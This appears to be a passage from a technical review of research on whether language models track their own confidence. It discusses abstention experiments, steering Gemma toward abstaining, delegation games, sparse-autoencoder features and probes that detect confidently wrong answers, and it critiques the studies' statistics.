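On the letter-strength account, a model decides whether to answer or abstain based on the gap in strength between the option letters. Results from the visual contrast task fit this account, since Kumaran and colleagues found that Qwen mostly withheld answers with a small logit difference. Factual questions are a harder test because the model may lack the knowledge to answer. The same group studied factual questions in the experiment that produced GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1.

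### One set of questions in four phases

Kumaran and colleagues started from SimpleQA, a collection of about 4,000 difficult factual questions, and turned some of them into multiple choice. Another model wrote three wrong options for each question: one similar to the right answer, one less similar and one unrelated. For example, one question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offers Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The researchers fitted each model's temperature on 1,000 questions and used another 1,000 for the experiment, which had four phases:

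1. The model chooses one of four numbered options and can't abstain. The researchers record its letter confidence and, in a separate run, its verbal confidence.
2. The model gets the same questions, with "5" as a way to abstain.
3. The researchers steer one model, Gemma 3 27B, on 500 of the questions.
4. The researchers tell the model to abstain whenever its confidence is below a threshold, which they vary from 0% to 100%.

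The first phase has no abstention option, so its letter confidence can't already reflect a decision to abstain.

#### Abstaining without a set threshold

The second-phase prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and recommended answering "5" unless one option was clearly correct. Every question did have a correct option.

| Model | Accuracy in phase 1 | Abstention in phase 2 | Accuracy when answering | Implicit threshold |
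|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

The fourth column is calculated from the paper's shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's own figures for Gemma and Qwen, 60.5% and 73.1%, are slightly higher and don't match those shares. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

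The implicit threshold is the confidence at which a model abstains half the time. It comes from a logistic regression that predicts abstention in the second phase from letter confidence in the first. With letter confidence as the only predictor, the fit for GPT-4o is

P(abstain) = σ(2.746 − 4.871 × confidence)

where σ is the logistic function. The chance of abstaining is 69% at a confidence of 0.4 and 24% at 0.8, so the threshold is a gradual transition and not a sharp cutoff. This equation reaches 50% at a confidence of about 56%, well below the 77% that Kumaran and colleagues report. The higher figure matches their fit with several other predictors, so GPT-4o's threshold depends a good deal on what else the regression includes.

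The other predictors tested whether the model abstains for reasons unrelated to its confidence. They were the question's difficulty (GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with shuffled options), how closely Wikipedia search results matched the question, and ten numbers summarising its wording and topic. Letter confidence alone predicted abstention far better, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, compared with 0.005 to 0.019 for the others. A pseudo-R² of 0 means no better than predicting the average, and higher values mean a better fit.

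Still, 0.106 is low, and abstention didn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. Assuming GPT-4o would have kept its first-phase answers, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 69% of those it gave.

The model also compared the options again in the second phase. GPT-4o's original choice was still the strongest of the four real options on 82% of questions. Letter confidence from the first phase is therefore an imperfect measure of letter strength when the model decides whether to abstain.

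### Steering Gemma towards "5"

To test whether confidence causes abstention, which the regressions can't show, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B with the vector described earlier, which contrasts questions where the best option scored far above "5" with questions where it didn't. They scaled the vector to 3% of the residual stream's length and multiplied it by up to 2 in either direction. Without steering, the abstention rate was about 28%. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

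A direction in Gemma's middle layers controls abstention, but the experiment doesn't show what the direction represents. In the high-confidence group, the best option had an average probability of 0.64 and "5" had 0.12. In the low-confidence group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. If we exclude "5" and rescale the probabilities of the real options to sum to 1, the best option gets about 0.73 in the first group and 0.40 in the second. The groups therefore differ both in confidence among the real options and in the probability of "5", and the vector could affect abstention through either.

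Steering had little effect on how well Gemma chose which questions to answer. When steered most strongly towards abstaining, it answered about a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered most strongly towards answering, it answered 93% of them, and its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 53.7%.

#### What the mediation analysis counts as confidence

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the steering effect to a redistribution of confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. The first figure depends on how they measured redistribution:

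shift = change in the best real option's probability − change in the probability of "5"

This measure includes the probability of "5", which is the weakness described earlier. Suppose that, after temperature scaling, the leading option has a logit of 1, the other three have 0 and "5" has 0.6. Now suppose steering does nothing except add 1 to the logit of "5".

| | Leading option | Each other real option | "5" | Leading option's share among the real options |
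|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| After | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The model switches from answering to abstaining. The shift is −0.33, so under this analysis, a loss of confidence would explain the switch, even though the probabilities of the real options relative to one another have not changed. The researchers report a correlation of −0.89 between the changes in the two probabilities, which they interpret as a coherent transfer from abstaining to answering. Part of this correlation arises because the five probabilities must add up to 1.

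The percentages also don't add up to 100%. The two pathways together account for 93.3% of the total effect, and the remaining direct effect (−0.32 out of −0.82) accounts for another 39%. The sum is about 132% because the three parts only approximate the total. Controlling for question difficulty changed the main share little (to 71.0%), but it doesn't remove the probability of "5" from the measure.

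A better mediator would be the change in letter confidence among the four real options, excluding "5". Kumaran and colleagues calculated probabilities this way when they compared the first two phases, but not in the mediation analysis. If steering changed abstention without changing this quantity, that would count against the letter-strength account.

### Telling the model when to abstain

In the fourth phase, the model was prompted to estimate silently, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be right, then give the answer if the estimate was above the threshold and "5" to abstain if it wasn't. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. Letter confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they declined. For GPT-4o, adding it as a predictor alongside the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241.

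From each regression, the researchers calculated the threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain:

indifference threshold = shift + scale × letter confidence

A model that followed the instruction exactly, using its letter confidence as the estimate, would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. For example, at 80% confidence, it would be indifferent between answering and abstaining when the threshold was 80%.

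| Model | Scale | Shift | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |

At 80% confidence, GPT-4o still abstained about half the time when the prompt told it to answer if it was more than 46% sure, so 46% was its indifference threshold. DeepSeek seems to follow the instruction best, and Kumaran and colleagues call it essentially well calibrated. However, these figures leave out the regression's term for question difficulty. Including it, at average difficulty, would raise DeepSeek's indifference threshold to about 96% and Gemma's to about 62%, so DeepSeek would be too willing to answer.

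The prompt's wording also had a large effect on abstention. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's letter confidence from the first phase was the same whichever paraphrase it later received, so letter strength can't be the only influence on how often a model abstains. The letter-strength account is compatible with this result because it allows instructions to change how low confidence must be before the model abstains. The other two accounts also allow this, so the fourth phase does little to distinguish between the three.

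### Verbal confidence as a second predictor

The first argument that abstention depends on more than letter strength comes from verbal confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after they accounted for letter confidence and the other predictors. Letter confidence also helped predict abstention after they accounted for verbal confidence. The table shows the second-phase results from fits that include the other predictors.

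| Model | AUROC for correctness, letter | AUROC for correctness, verbal | Correlation between the two | Fit to abstention, letter | Fit to abstention, verbal | Fit to abstention, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

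(On the separate questions used to fit the temperatures, the paper gives much higher AUROCs for letter confidence, from 0.81 to 0.90, and doesn't explain the difference.)

Kumaran and colleagues take this to suggest that abstention also depends on a partly independent evaluation of the answer, in line with Fleming and Daw's second-order confidence. But verbal confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones, so the signal behind it is unlikely to be a state of knowing. Gemma's verbal confidence is close to chance at 0.53, yet it predicts abstention better than letter confidence does. The signal might instead be a general caution about certain questions or answers, which lowers the rating and encourages abstention.

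The regressions may also miss some of the information in the letter logits. Letter confidence predicted abstention much less well before temperature scaling. Scaling improved GPT-4o's fit from 0.063 to 0.153, a bigger gain than adding verbal confidence gave. The same was true for DeepSeek and Qwen, but not for Gemma. Temperature scaling mainly spreads out confidence values that were bunched near 1, which suits a regression that assumes a smooth relationship. If rescaling alone matters this much, the full set of letter logits might predict abstention even better, and verbal confidence might then add less.

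Two measures can also each improve a prediction when both reflect the same underlying quantity. Suppose abstention depends on a single internal confidence, and letter confidence from the first phase and verbal confidence are both noisy measures of it. If each has a correlation of 0.6 with internal confidence and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.36, about what the researchers found. Either measure alone then explains 36% of the variation in internal confidence, but the two together explain 53%. Verbal confidence would therefore pass the test for an independent contribution even though it measures the same quantity as letter confidence.

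The underlying quantity in this example could be an earlier representation, as in the shared-source account, or the gap between the letters in the second phase. The first phase would measure that gap imperfectly because the model compares the options again.

### What the vector before the answer adds

The evidence from Gemma's activations is stronger. Kumaran and colleagues took the residual-stream vector at the last token before the answer, again from the first phase, and trained linear probes on about 2,000 questions. At layer 37 of 62, the vector explained 58% of the variation in letter confidence and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. Adding the vector to letter confidence as a predictor raised the explained share of verbal confidence by 27 percentage points, and adding it to verbal confidence raised the explained share of letter confidence by 45 points. When the vector was already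 a predictor, adding either confidence measure raised the explained share of the other by less than half a point.

If the strict letter-strength account were right and the baseline captured the letters well, the 27 points should have been close to zero. But a straight-line fit on a single confidence figure may not capture the letters well. Even at the final layer, where the vector completely determines letter confidence, a linear probe explained only 74% of it.

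However, the probes' accuracy for verbal confidence peaked around layers 37 to 40 and then declined, while their accuracy for letter confidence kept rising to the last layer. We would expect this if both measures depended on the same middle-layer representation and the last layers specialized in producing the letter.

#### Predicting abstention from the first phase

The researchers also used the first-phase vectors to predict which questions Gemma would decline in the second phase. After they controlled for letter and verbal confidence, the vectors still separated declined questions from answered ones with an AUROC of 0.77. When they also controlled for the probabilities of all four options, the top option's lead over the second, and the entropy, the AUROC fell only to 0.75. These controls cover the letter probabilities much more fully than those in the verbal-confidence analysis, so the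 remaining signal is the study's best evidence that abstention depends on more than letter strength.

Kumaran and colleagues don't establish what this signal is. One candidate is how well the best option fits in absolute terms. To follow the abstention prompt, the model had to judge whether any option was clearly correct, which it can't do just by comparing the options with each other. The scores that Wong and colleagues decoded at the line breaks after each option could provide this kind of information.

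The vector might also help predict how the letter gap will change under the new prompt. In that case, the letters in the second phase could still determine abstention. Checking this would require adding the second phase's option logits, excluding "5", to the analysis and then intervening on whatever signal remains.

Little evidence suggests that this signal is knowledge of the right answer. A probe trained to predict correctness from the same position reached an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below letter confidence at 0.62. The part of the probe's output that the two confidence measures didn't explain predicted abstention barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. But a probe this weak could easily miss such knowledge, so the result doesn't rule it out.

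#### Activations before the options

As a control, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the last token of the question, before any options appear. These probes predicted both confidence measures worse than guessing the average would. The researchers conclude that the confidence signal emerges as the model processes the options.

That conclusion is reasonable for confidence in a chosen option, which the probes had to predict, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model has an internal signal that it can answer a question. In the award question, a model with no information about the winner might still be fairly confident in Sugeno if it rules out a bridge and a famous chemist. On another question, it might have plenty of information about the subject but low confidence in its choice because two options are very similar. A signal like P(IK) could be present in both cases and still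 fail to predict letter confidence. The natural target for a question-only probe is whether the model can answer the question without options, as in the work on P(IK) and by Miao and Ungar.

Vectors from the end of the question weakly predicted whether Gemma would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for both confidence measures (AUROC 0.62). Controlling for difficulty, topic and the Wikipedia match lowered the AUROC only to 0.60, so something in the question alone seems to influence whether Gemma abstains. It could be a faint signal of whether Gemma knows the answer, or a tendency to abstain on certain kinds of question that the controls didn't capture. The ten numbers that summarised each question's wording and topic would have missed a good deal, because they retained only 23% of the variation in the original summaries.

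### Delegating a question to a teammate

Prompts that recommend caution may make a model abstain for reasons that have little to do with its confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead uses the Delegate Game, inspired by experiments in which animals can opt out of difficult trials. The model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt includes 50 earlier questions, showing the model's own answers and whether the teammate's answers were correct, so the model can work out how good its teammate is. A separate baseline test shows which questions the model gets right when it has to answer.

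A model that registers its own confidence should answer the questions it got right at baseline and delegate the others. But a model could also succeed by delegating whatever looks hard. To separate these strategies, Ackerman calculated the correlation between correctness at baseline and the decision to answer, controlling for surface cues such as the subject, the type of answer, the question's length, the share of characters that weren't letters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

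Many of the 17 models still showed a significant correlation between their decisions to delegate and whether they had been right. It was generally higher in newer and more capable models but never exceeded about 0.3. A model can follow its confidence perfectly and still keep a question that it gets wrong, so Ackerman also used the entropy of the letter probabilities at baseline, which is low when one letter clearly leads. The correlation between this entropy and the decision reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. So a model's delegation followed its earlier uncertainty about the letters more closely than it followed correctness.

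This fits the letter-strength account. But the final letter probabilities aren't available while the model is still computing its output, so Ackerman suggests that it uses an earlier internal signal that correlates with them. The game's results are consistent with a signal that shares a source with the letter probabilities, and also with a comparison between letters slightly earlier in the network.

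In the standard game, the symbol for delegating competes directly with the answer letters. If no letter is strong, the delegation symbol can be chosen without any assessment of confidence, just as "5" can in Gemma. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model first outputs only whether it will answer or delegate, and is shown the question again if it chooses to answer. The models generally still delegated more when their baseline entropy was high, but the effect was smaller, so direct competition between symbols seems to explain only part of it.

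#### Cues that have little to do with knowledge

The surface cues that Ackerman controlled for often predicted delegation at least as well as correctness or entropy did. Nearly 30% of the significant cues predicted delegation in the opposite direction from what baseline accuracy would justify. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though their baseline accuracy on those questions was above average. Their delegation seems to have followed a general expectation of which questions are hard.

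Ackerman also asked models how confident they were. Compared with delegation, these ratings generally followed surface cues more closely and baseline entropy less closely. This could explain some of the contribution that verbal confidence makes in Kumaran and colleagues' study. If ratings and abstention both depend on how hard a question looks, they will correlate in ways that letter confidence doesn't predict. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for difficulty and topic, but only with rough measures.

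Most models also used their confidence badly. OpenAI's models tended to answer too often, whatever the teammate's record. When models chose to answer, their answers differed from baseline nearly 30% of the time. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than the better of two fixed strategies, always answering or always delegating. It gained 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

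#### Multiple choice and short answers

If models judged their confidence only by comparing option letters, they should be unable to judge it on questions without options. Ackerman used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short-answer questions, and also made a version of each in the other format to separate the effect of format from that of subject.

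An interim report on these experiments, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, at first seemed to show a large difference between multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on the multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on the short-answer factual ones. Several of the models that failed on the factual questions succeeded when the same questions included answer options.

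Factors other than the quality of the confidence signal explained much of this difference. Some models delegated far too much or too little in one format, which can hide a useful signal. Models also changed some answers between the baseline and the game. These changes did more damage in the short-answer version, because a guess at an obscure fact is almost never right, while a guess among four options is right about a quarter of the time. The formats looked much more alike when the interim report instead measured how well delegation decisions matched baseline correctness. In the later paper, Ackerman found no significant difference between them (P = 0.08), but a P value that close to the usual 0.05 cutoff is weak evidence that the formats are equivalent.

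Confidence therefore doesn't seem to depend on having option letters to compare. This is consistent with a broader first-order account, because a model writing a short answer can use the strength of the words it is about to produce. Ackerman didn't calculate entropy for short answers because the same answer can be worded in many ways. As a result, we can't tell whether delegation followed answer strength equally well in both formats.

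### Avoiding an answer that isn't in the prompt

A model might be able to detect how confident it is without being able to predict its own answer. Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether it can predict its answer. The game gives the model a question from the baseline test, a message that its previous answer was wrong, which may or may not be true, and an instruction to choose a different one. The prompt doesn't include the previous answer, so the model has to predict what it would normally answer and avoid it.

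Models change some answers when only the wording changes, so in a control condition the message tells the model that its previous answer was lost in transmission. Ackerman subtracted the rate of changed answers in this control from the rate in the test condition, then divided the difference by the largest increase possible over the control. Many models changed their answers more often than in the control, but even the best reached only about half the possible increase. Results for the multiple-choice and short-answer versions didn't differ significantly (P = 0.26).

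Models could also change their answers by picking at random, choosing an implausible option or making their choices noisier. The letter probabilities help test for these strategies. When models switched, they often chose the option that had ranked second at baseline. In the interim report, GPT-4o did this on 73% of its changed answers to factual questions, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among the other three options. Some models, including Grok 3, had higher entropy in the game than at baseline, so they may have been adding noise. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all the tests on both sets of questions.

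Ackerman also found that models changed their answers more often when their baseline entropy was higher. (The interim report gives the opposite direction, but the later paper covers more models.) More switching under uncertainty makes more sense if the message weakens the leading option by a limited amount than if the model works out its usual answer and then avoids it. If the message lowered the leading option's logit by 1, for example, the second choice would overcome a lead of 0.5 but not one of 1.5. A model that was avoiding its usual answer should instead switch more often when one option clearly leads, because the usual answer is then easiest to identify.

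Even this simple mechanism has to act specifically on the leading option, so some part of the network must encode which option is leading before the model answers. The mechanism also doesn't explain why the interim report found lower entropy in the game for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, since weakening the leading option would tend to raise entropy.

The models that did best in this game weren't generally the ones that delegated best, and Ackerman suggests that anticipating an answer and judging confidence in it are separate abilities. If both relied on the same gap between answer letters, we might expect the same models to do well at both. But OpenAI's models, which did well in this game, were also the most reluctant to delegate, which could have hidden a good confidence signal.

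## Whether any internal signal detects a confident wrong answer

The three accounts differ most when one letter scores far above the others and is wrong. Suppose a model answers the liquid metal question incorrectly, giving gallium a probability of 0.97. Letter confidence can't flag this error, so the model could detect it only under the other two accounts. Under the shared-source account, it could do so only if the earlier representation contains information that doesn't reach the letters.

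If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a letter confidence of 0.97, about 30 of them are wrong. The accounts differ on whether anything else in the network distinguishes those 30 from the other 970.

An AUROC measured over all of a model's answers doesn't show whether a signal detects confident wrong answers. Suppose a model is confident on half its questions and gets 90% of those right, and is unsure on the other half and gets 40% right. A signal that only distinguishes the two halves has an AUROC of 0.77 over all the answers, but 0.5 among the confident ones.

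Some confident errors may be undetectable from inside the network. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes a model that is confidently wrong because it lacks the right information from one that is confidently wrong despite having it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models make errors even when they have the knowledge. In those cases, the network might contain some trace of the conflict. But a model might instead have learned a strong association between gallium and melting, because gallium melts in the hand, and have learned nothing that contradicts it.

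*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that errors based on learned associations resemble the recall of true facts. It concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it learned, true or false. Those states could therefore be used to detect guesses, but not errors based on learned associations.

### Features for uncertainty and for error

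In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for separate signals of uncertainty and correctness in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used half of the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set to find features and the other half to check the results. For each question, they calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. They called the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest entropy uncertain, and left out the rest.

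They then compared each feature's activity on confident correct answers with its activity on uncertain correct answers and on confident wrong answers. These comparisons gave three groups of features.

| Group | More active when uncertain | More active on confident errors | Features in Llama | Features in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | Yes | No | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | No | Yes | 255 | 3,778 |
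| Confounded | Yes | Yes | 102 | 934 |

The pure incorrectness features are more plausible candidates for detecting confident errors than the confounded features, because the comparison doesn't fully hold confidence constant. Suppose the model is calibrated, and half of its confident answers have a letter confidence of 0.99 and half have 0.90. About 91% of the errors then come from the 0.90 half, but only 48% of the right answers do. A feature that tracked only entropy would therefore be more active on the errors and could count as confounded.

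#### What happens without them

To test what the features do, Patel's team set them to zero at the last token of the prompt. The largest drop in accuracy from removing a single pure uncertainty feature was 10.2 percentage points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma. The researchers call the pure uncertainty features as a group functionally essential, but the ones whose removal lowered accuracy most were in the last layers, close to the letter logits. Removing one might just push the model towards the wrong letters, in which case the drop would be weak evidence about how the model represents uncertainty.

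Individually removing each of 137 pure incorrectness features in Llama changed accuracy by an average of only −0.03 points.

For the confounded group, the researchers selected features whose individual removal reduced entropy without lowering accuracy. They then removed all these features together on the second half of the questions.

| Model | Features removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
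|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 61.91% | 63.01% | 0.824 | 0.205 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 67.65% | 67.85% | 0.529 | 0.278 |

Removing random features chosen in the same way changed very little. Patel and colleagues conclude that the confounded features harm the model's output, but removing them probably makes confident errors more common. Llama still gets 37% of the questions wrong, and an entropy of 0.205 is close to that of a 95–5 split between two letters, assuming natural logarithms. Many errors that the model used to make with low confidence must now come with high confidence. The features seem to lower the model's confidence, much as entropy neurons do.

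#### Why the incorrectness features might be inert

The researchers measured only accuracy and letter entropy, so the inertness of the pure incorrectness features is weaker evidence than it seems. On the knowing-state account, removing an error signal should change the model's stated confidence or its decision to abstain, but may not affect the answer letters. The account therefore predicts this result, but we would also expect it if the features had no function.

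Other evidence makes the second explanation more likely. Classifiers that Patel's team trained on these features predicted correctness on new questions barely better than chance at every layer. Some of the features may have been flukes, because the team tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. Between 25 and 50 of every 1,000 unrelated features would pass by chance. Which features counted as pure incorrectness features also depended on the cutoff for confidence. When the team split the questions at the median entropy, only 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features kept that label, and most of the others were reclassified as confounded.

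An error signal could also be spread across many features that are each too weak to matter alone, so testing features one at a time could miss it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that no single feature in GPT-2 explained more than 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained at least 35%.

#### Three features compared with letter confidence

Patel and colleagues' best predictor used just three confounded features from layer 18 of Llama's 32 layers. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. When the model answered only if this predictor gave it at least a 60% chance of being right, it answered 53% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%.

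For comparison, the model was also given an "I don't know" option, which it rarely chose. It answered 91.2% of the questions and got 63.7% of those right. Most of the predictor's apparent advantage comes from answering fewer questions. With a lower threshold, the predictor answered 89.6% of the questions and got 66.0% of those right, only about two points better than the model did with the "I don't know" option.

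The entropy of the letter probabilities predicted slightly better than the three features, with an AUROC of 0.805. Patel and colleagues don't report whether the features add anything to entropy, or how accurate the model would be if it abstained based on entropy alone. We expect abstaining on entropy would give similar gains. The simplest interpretation is that the three features are an early estimate of letter confidence. They are also in the range of layers where Tulchinskii and colleagues found the attention heads that best identified the right option in the same model. This is consistent with the features and letter confidence sharing a source, but it isn't evidence that the model has a separate internal state for whether it knows the answer.

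The abstention rule also misses many confident wrong answers. By the paper's counts, about 26% of Llama's errors were on questions it still answered, and about 40% of the answers it withheld would have been right.

This could be tested directly on the same data. The confident quarter of the second half contains about 1,750 answers. If 10% of them were wrong, the AUROC of a useless signal would have a standard error of about 0.02, so even a weak error signal with an AUROC of 0.56 should be detectable.

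### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A model might have an error signal that existing features don't isolate. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) made such a signal more likely to show up by training ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model was given the question and its options, and estimated its chance of being right before answering.

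Yax and colleagues added small sets of trainable weights throughout each network and a linear readout at the end. They trained both to predict the probability that the original model gave to the right letter, then tested them on question categories that weren't in the training data. Before training, the models' stated percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the readout's correlation was 0.73. Some of this gain may come from using a direct readout instead of a stated number, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of training.

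#### Why confident errors separate two signals

The trained models could have been tracking either of two quantities:

accuracy = p(right letter)

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the letter probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 when one letter has all the probability and 0 when the letters are equal. It is therefore a form of letter confidence, and it doesn't depend on which letter is right. In the liquid metal question, the two quantities could take these values:

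| Letter probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury 0.97, each other option 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Mercury 0.50, gallium 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each option 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gallium 0.97, each other option 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the first three rows, accuracy and consistency rise and fall together, so a predictor that tracked either one would do well. In the last row, the model is confidently wrong, and only a predictor that tracked accuracy would give a low value.

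It is possible to work out what a model should predict if its letter probabilities are calibrated and are its only source of information. Option i is right with probability pᵢ, and if it is right, the model's accuracy is pᵢ. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is therefore

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²

This gives 0.94 for both the first and last rows of the table. Its minimum is 0.25, when all four options are equal.

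On unfamiliar topics, the trained models behaved much like this. One of them, Qwen3.5 9B, learned from questions in 18 medical categories and then made predictions about ophthalmology, physiology and skin. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were high when the model was reliably right and high again on many questions where its accuracy was near zero, so they formed a U when plotted against accuracy. No prediction was below 25%. Yax and colleagues suggest that the model uses consistency as a proxy for accuracy. If it has no other information that carries over to new topics, this is close to the best it can do.

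#### Learning a track record

On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training data included multiplications by longer numbers as well as additions and subtractions of one-digit numbers, so the model could learn how well it did on very similar problems. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science and medicine, the predictions tracked consistency instead. Across all the datasets, predictions tended to be closer to accuracy when a test question resembled the training questions.

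Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to third-person knowledge, because an outside observer could learn a model's track record in the same way. They call tracking consistency first-person, because it depends on how concentrated the model's own beliefs are. A learned track record can expose confident errors only on the kinds of question where training has already revealed them.

This is fairly strong evidence against a general error signal in these models. Training rewarded the use of any information that would expose a confident error, and it could change the network to extract that information. But the researchers don't report whether predictions separated right answers from wrong ones among questions with the same consistency, so a weak signal could exist despite the U-shaped pattern. Training might also have favoured cues that were easier to learn. Most of the models were small,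 with weights compressed to 4 bits.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the readout halfway through the network to check whether it was just picking up the final letter logits. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. Predictions for science and medicine still followed consistency, while the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic nearly disappeared. A network can therefore estimate how concentrated its letter probabilities will be without using the final logits, which fits the shared-source account. However, the training also changed the first half of the network, so the original models may not compute such an estimate there.

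### Probes on confident answers

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), which tests confident answers directly, provides the best evidence for an internal signal that output confidence misses. The models read an extract from a company's financial filing, reason in writing and give a number, rather than choosing from a list of answers. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of the two datasets, between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

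Wang trained linear probes to separate right from wrong answers and compared them with a classifier that combined token log-probabilities with P(True). The table gives their AUROCs on confident FinQA answers.

| Model | Combined output signals | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

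The activations contained information about confident errors that the output signals lacked, and much of it was present before the model wrote anything. The knowing-state account predicts this. However, a probe on an untrained, randomly initialised copy of Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.625 in a pilot test, so surface features of the text must predict some of the errors. That control covered all answers, not only the confident ones, but it suggests that much of the probes' success before the model answers comes from the question itself.

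The probes also transferred poorly. A probe trained on one of Wang's datasets lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC on the other, where it usually did worse than the output signals. Within one dataset, a probe can succeed by recognising the kinds of calculation that the model often gets wrong. The probe would then have learned a track record like the one Yax and colleagues found in arithmetic, but the model itself may not have learned it.

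Wang's output signals may also be a weaker baseline than letter confidence on multiple-choice questions answered directly, because Wang's models reasoned in writing before they answered.

#### Whether the right option is still in the vector

If a model has the knowledge to answer but chooses the wrong letter, a probe might recover the right option. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to predict the right option from the vector at the last token before the answer. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the probe was than the model's own choice.

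| Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and mathematics | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, humanities | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +21.3 | +19.6 |

On the science questions, the probes found almost nothing that the models' choices didn't already reflect. If these models often had the right answer in a form a linear probe can read but chose another letter, we would expect larger gains from probing. A model could still detect that its answer is doubtful without having a better one, so the result doesn't rule out an error signal.

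TruthfulQA is different because its questions target popular misconceptions, so a model may have learned both a myth and its correction. Its wrong answers would then be errors despite knowledge. But the probes were trained on labelled TruthfulQA questions, so they may have picked up features common to right answers in that dataset, such as more cautious wording. Park and colleagues saw a similar gap on a test of social bias, where "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions and the models choose it too rarely. A probe can learn to favour that option even if the model has no unused knowledge of the answer.

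### A shared sense of difficulty

Signals that predict errors within one dataset may reflect how hard a question is for models in general. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a model's confidence contains anything specific to that model. They had 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks.

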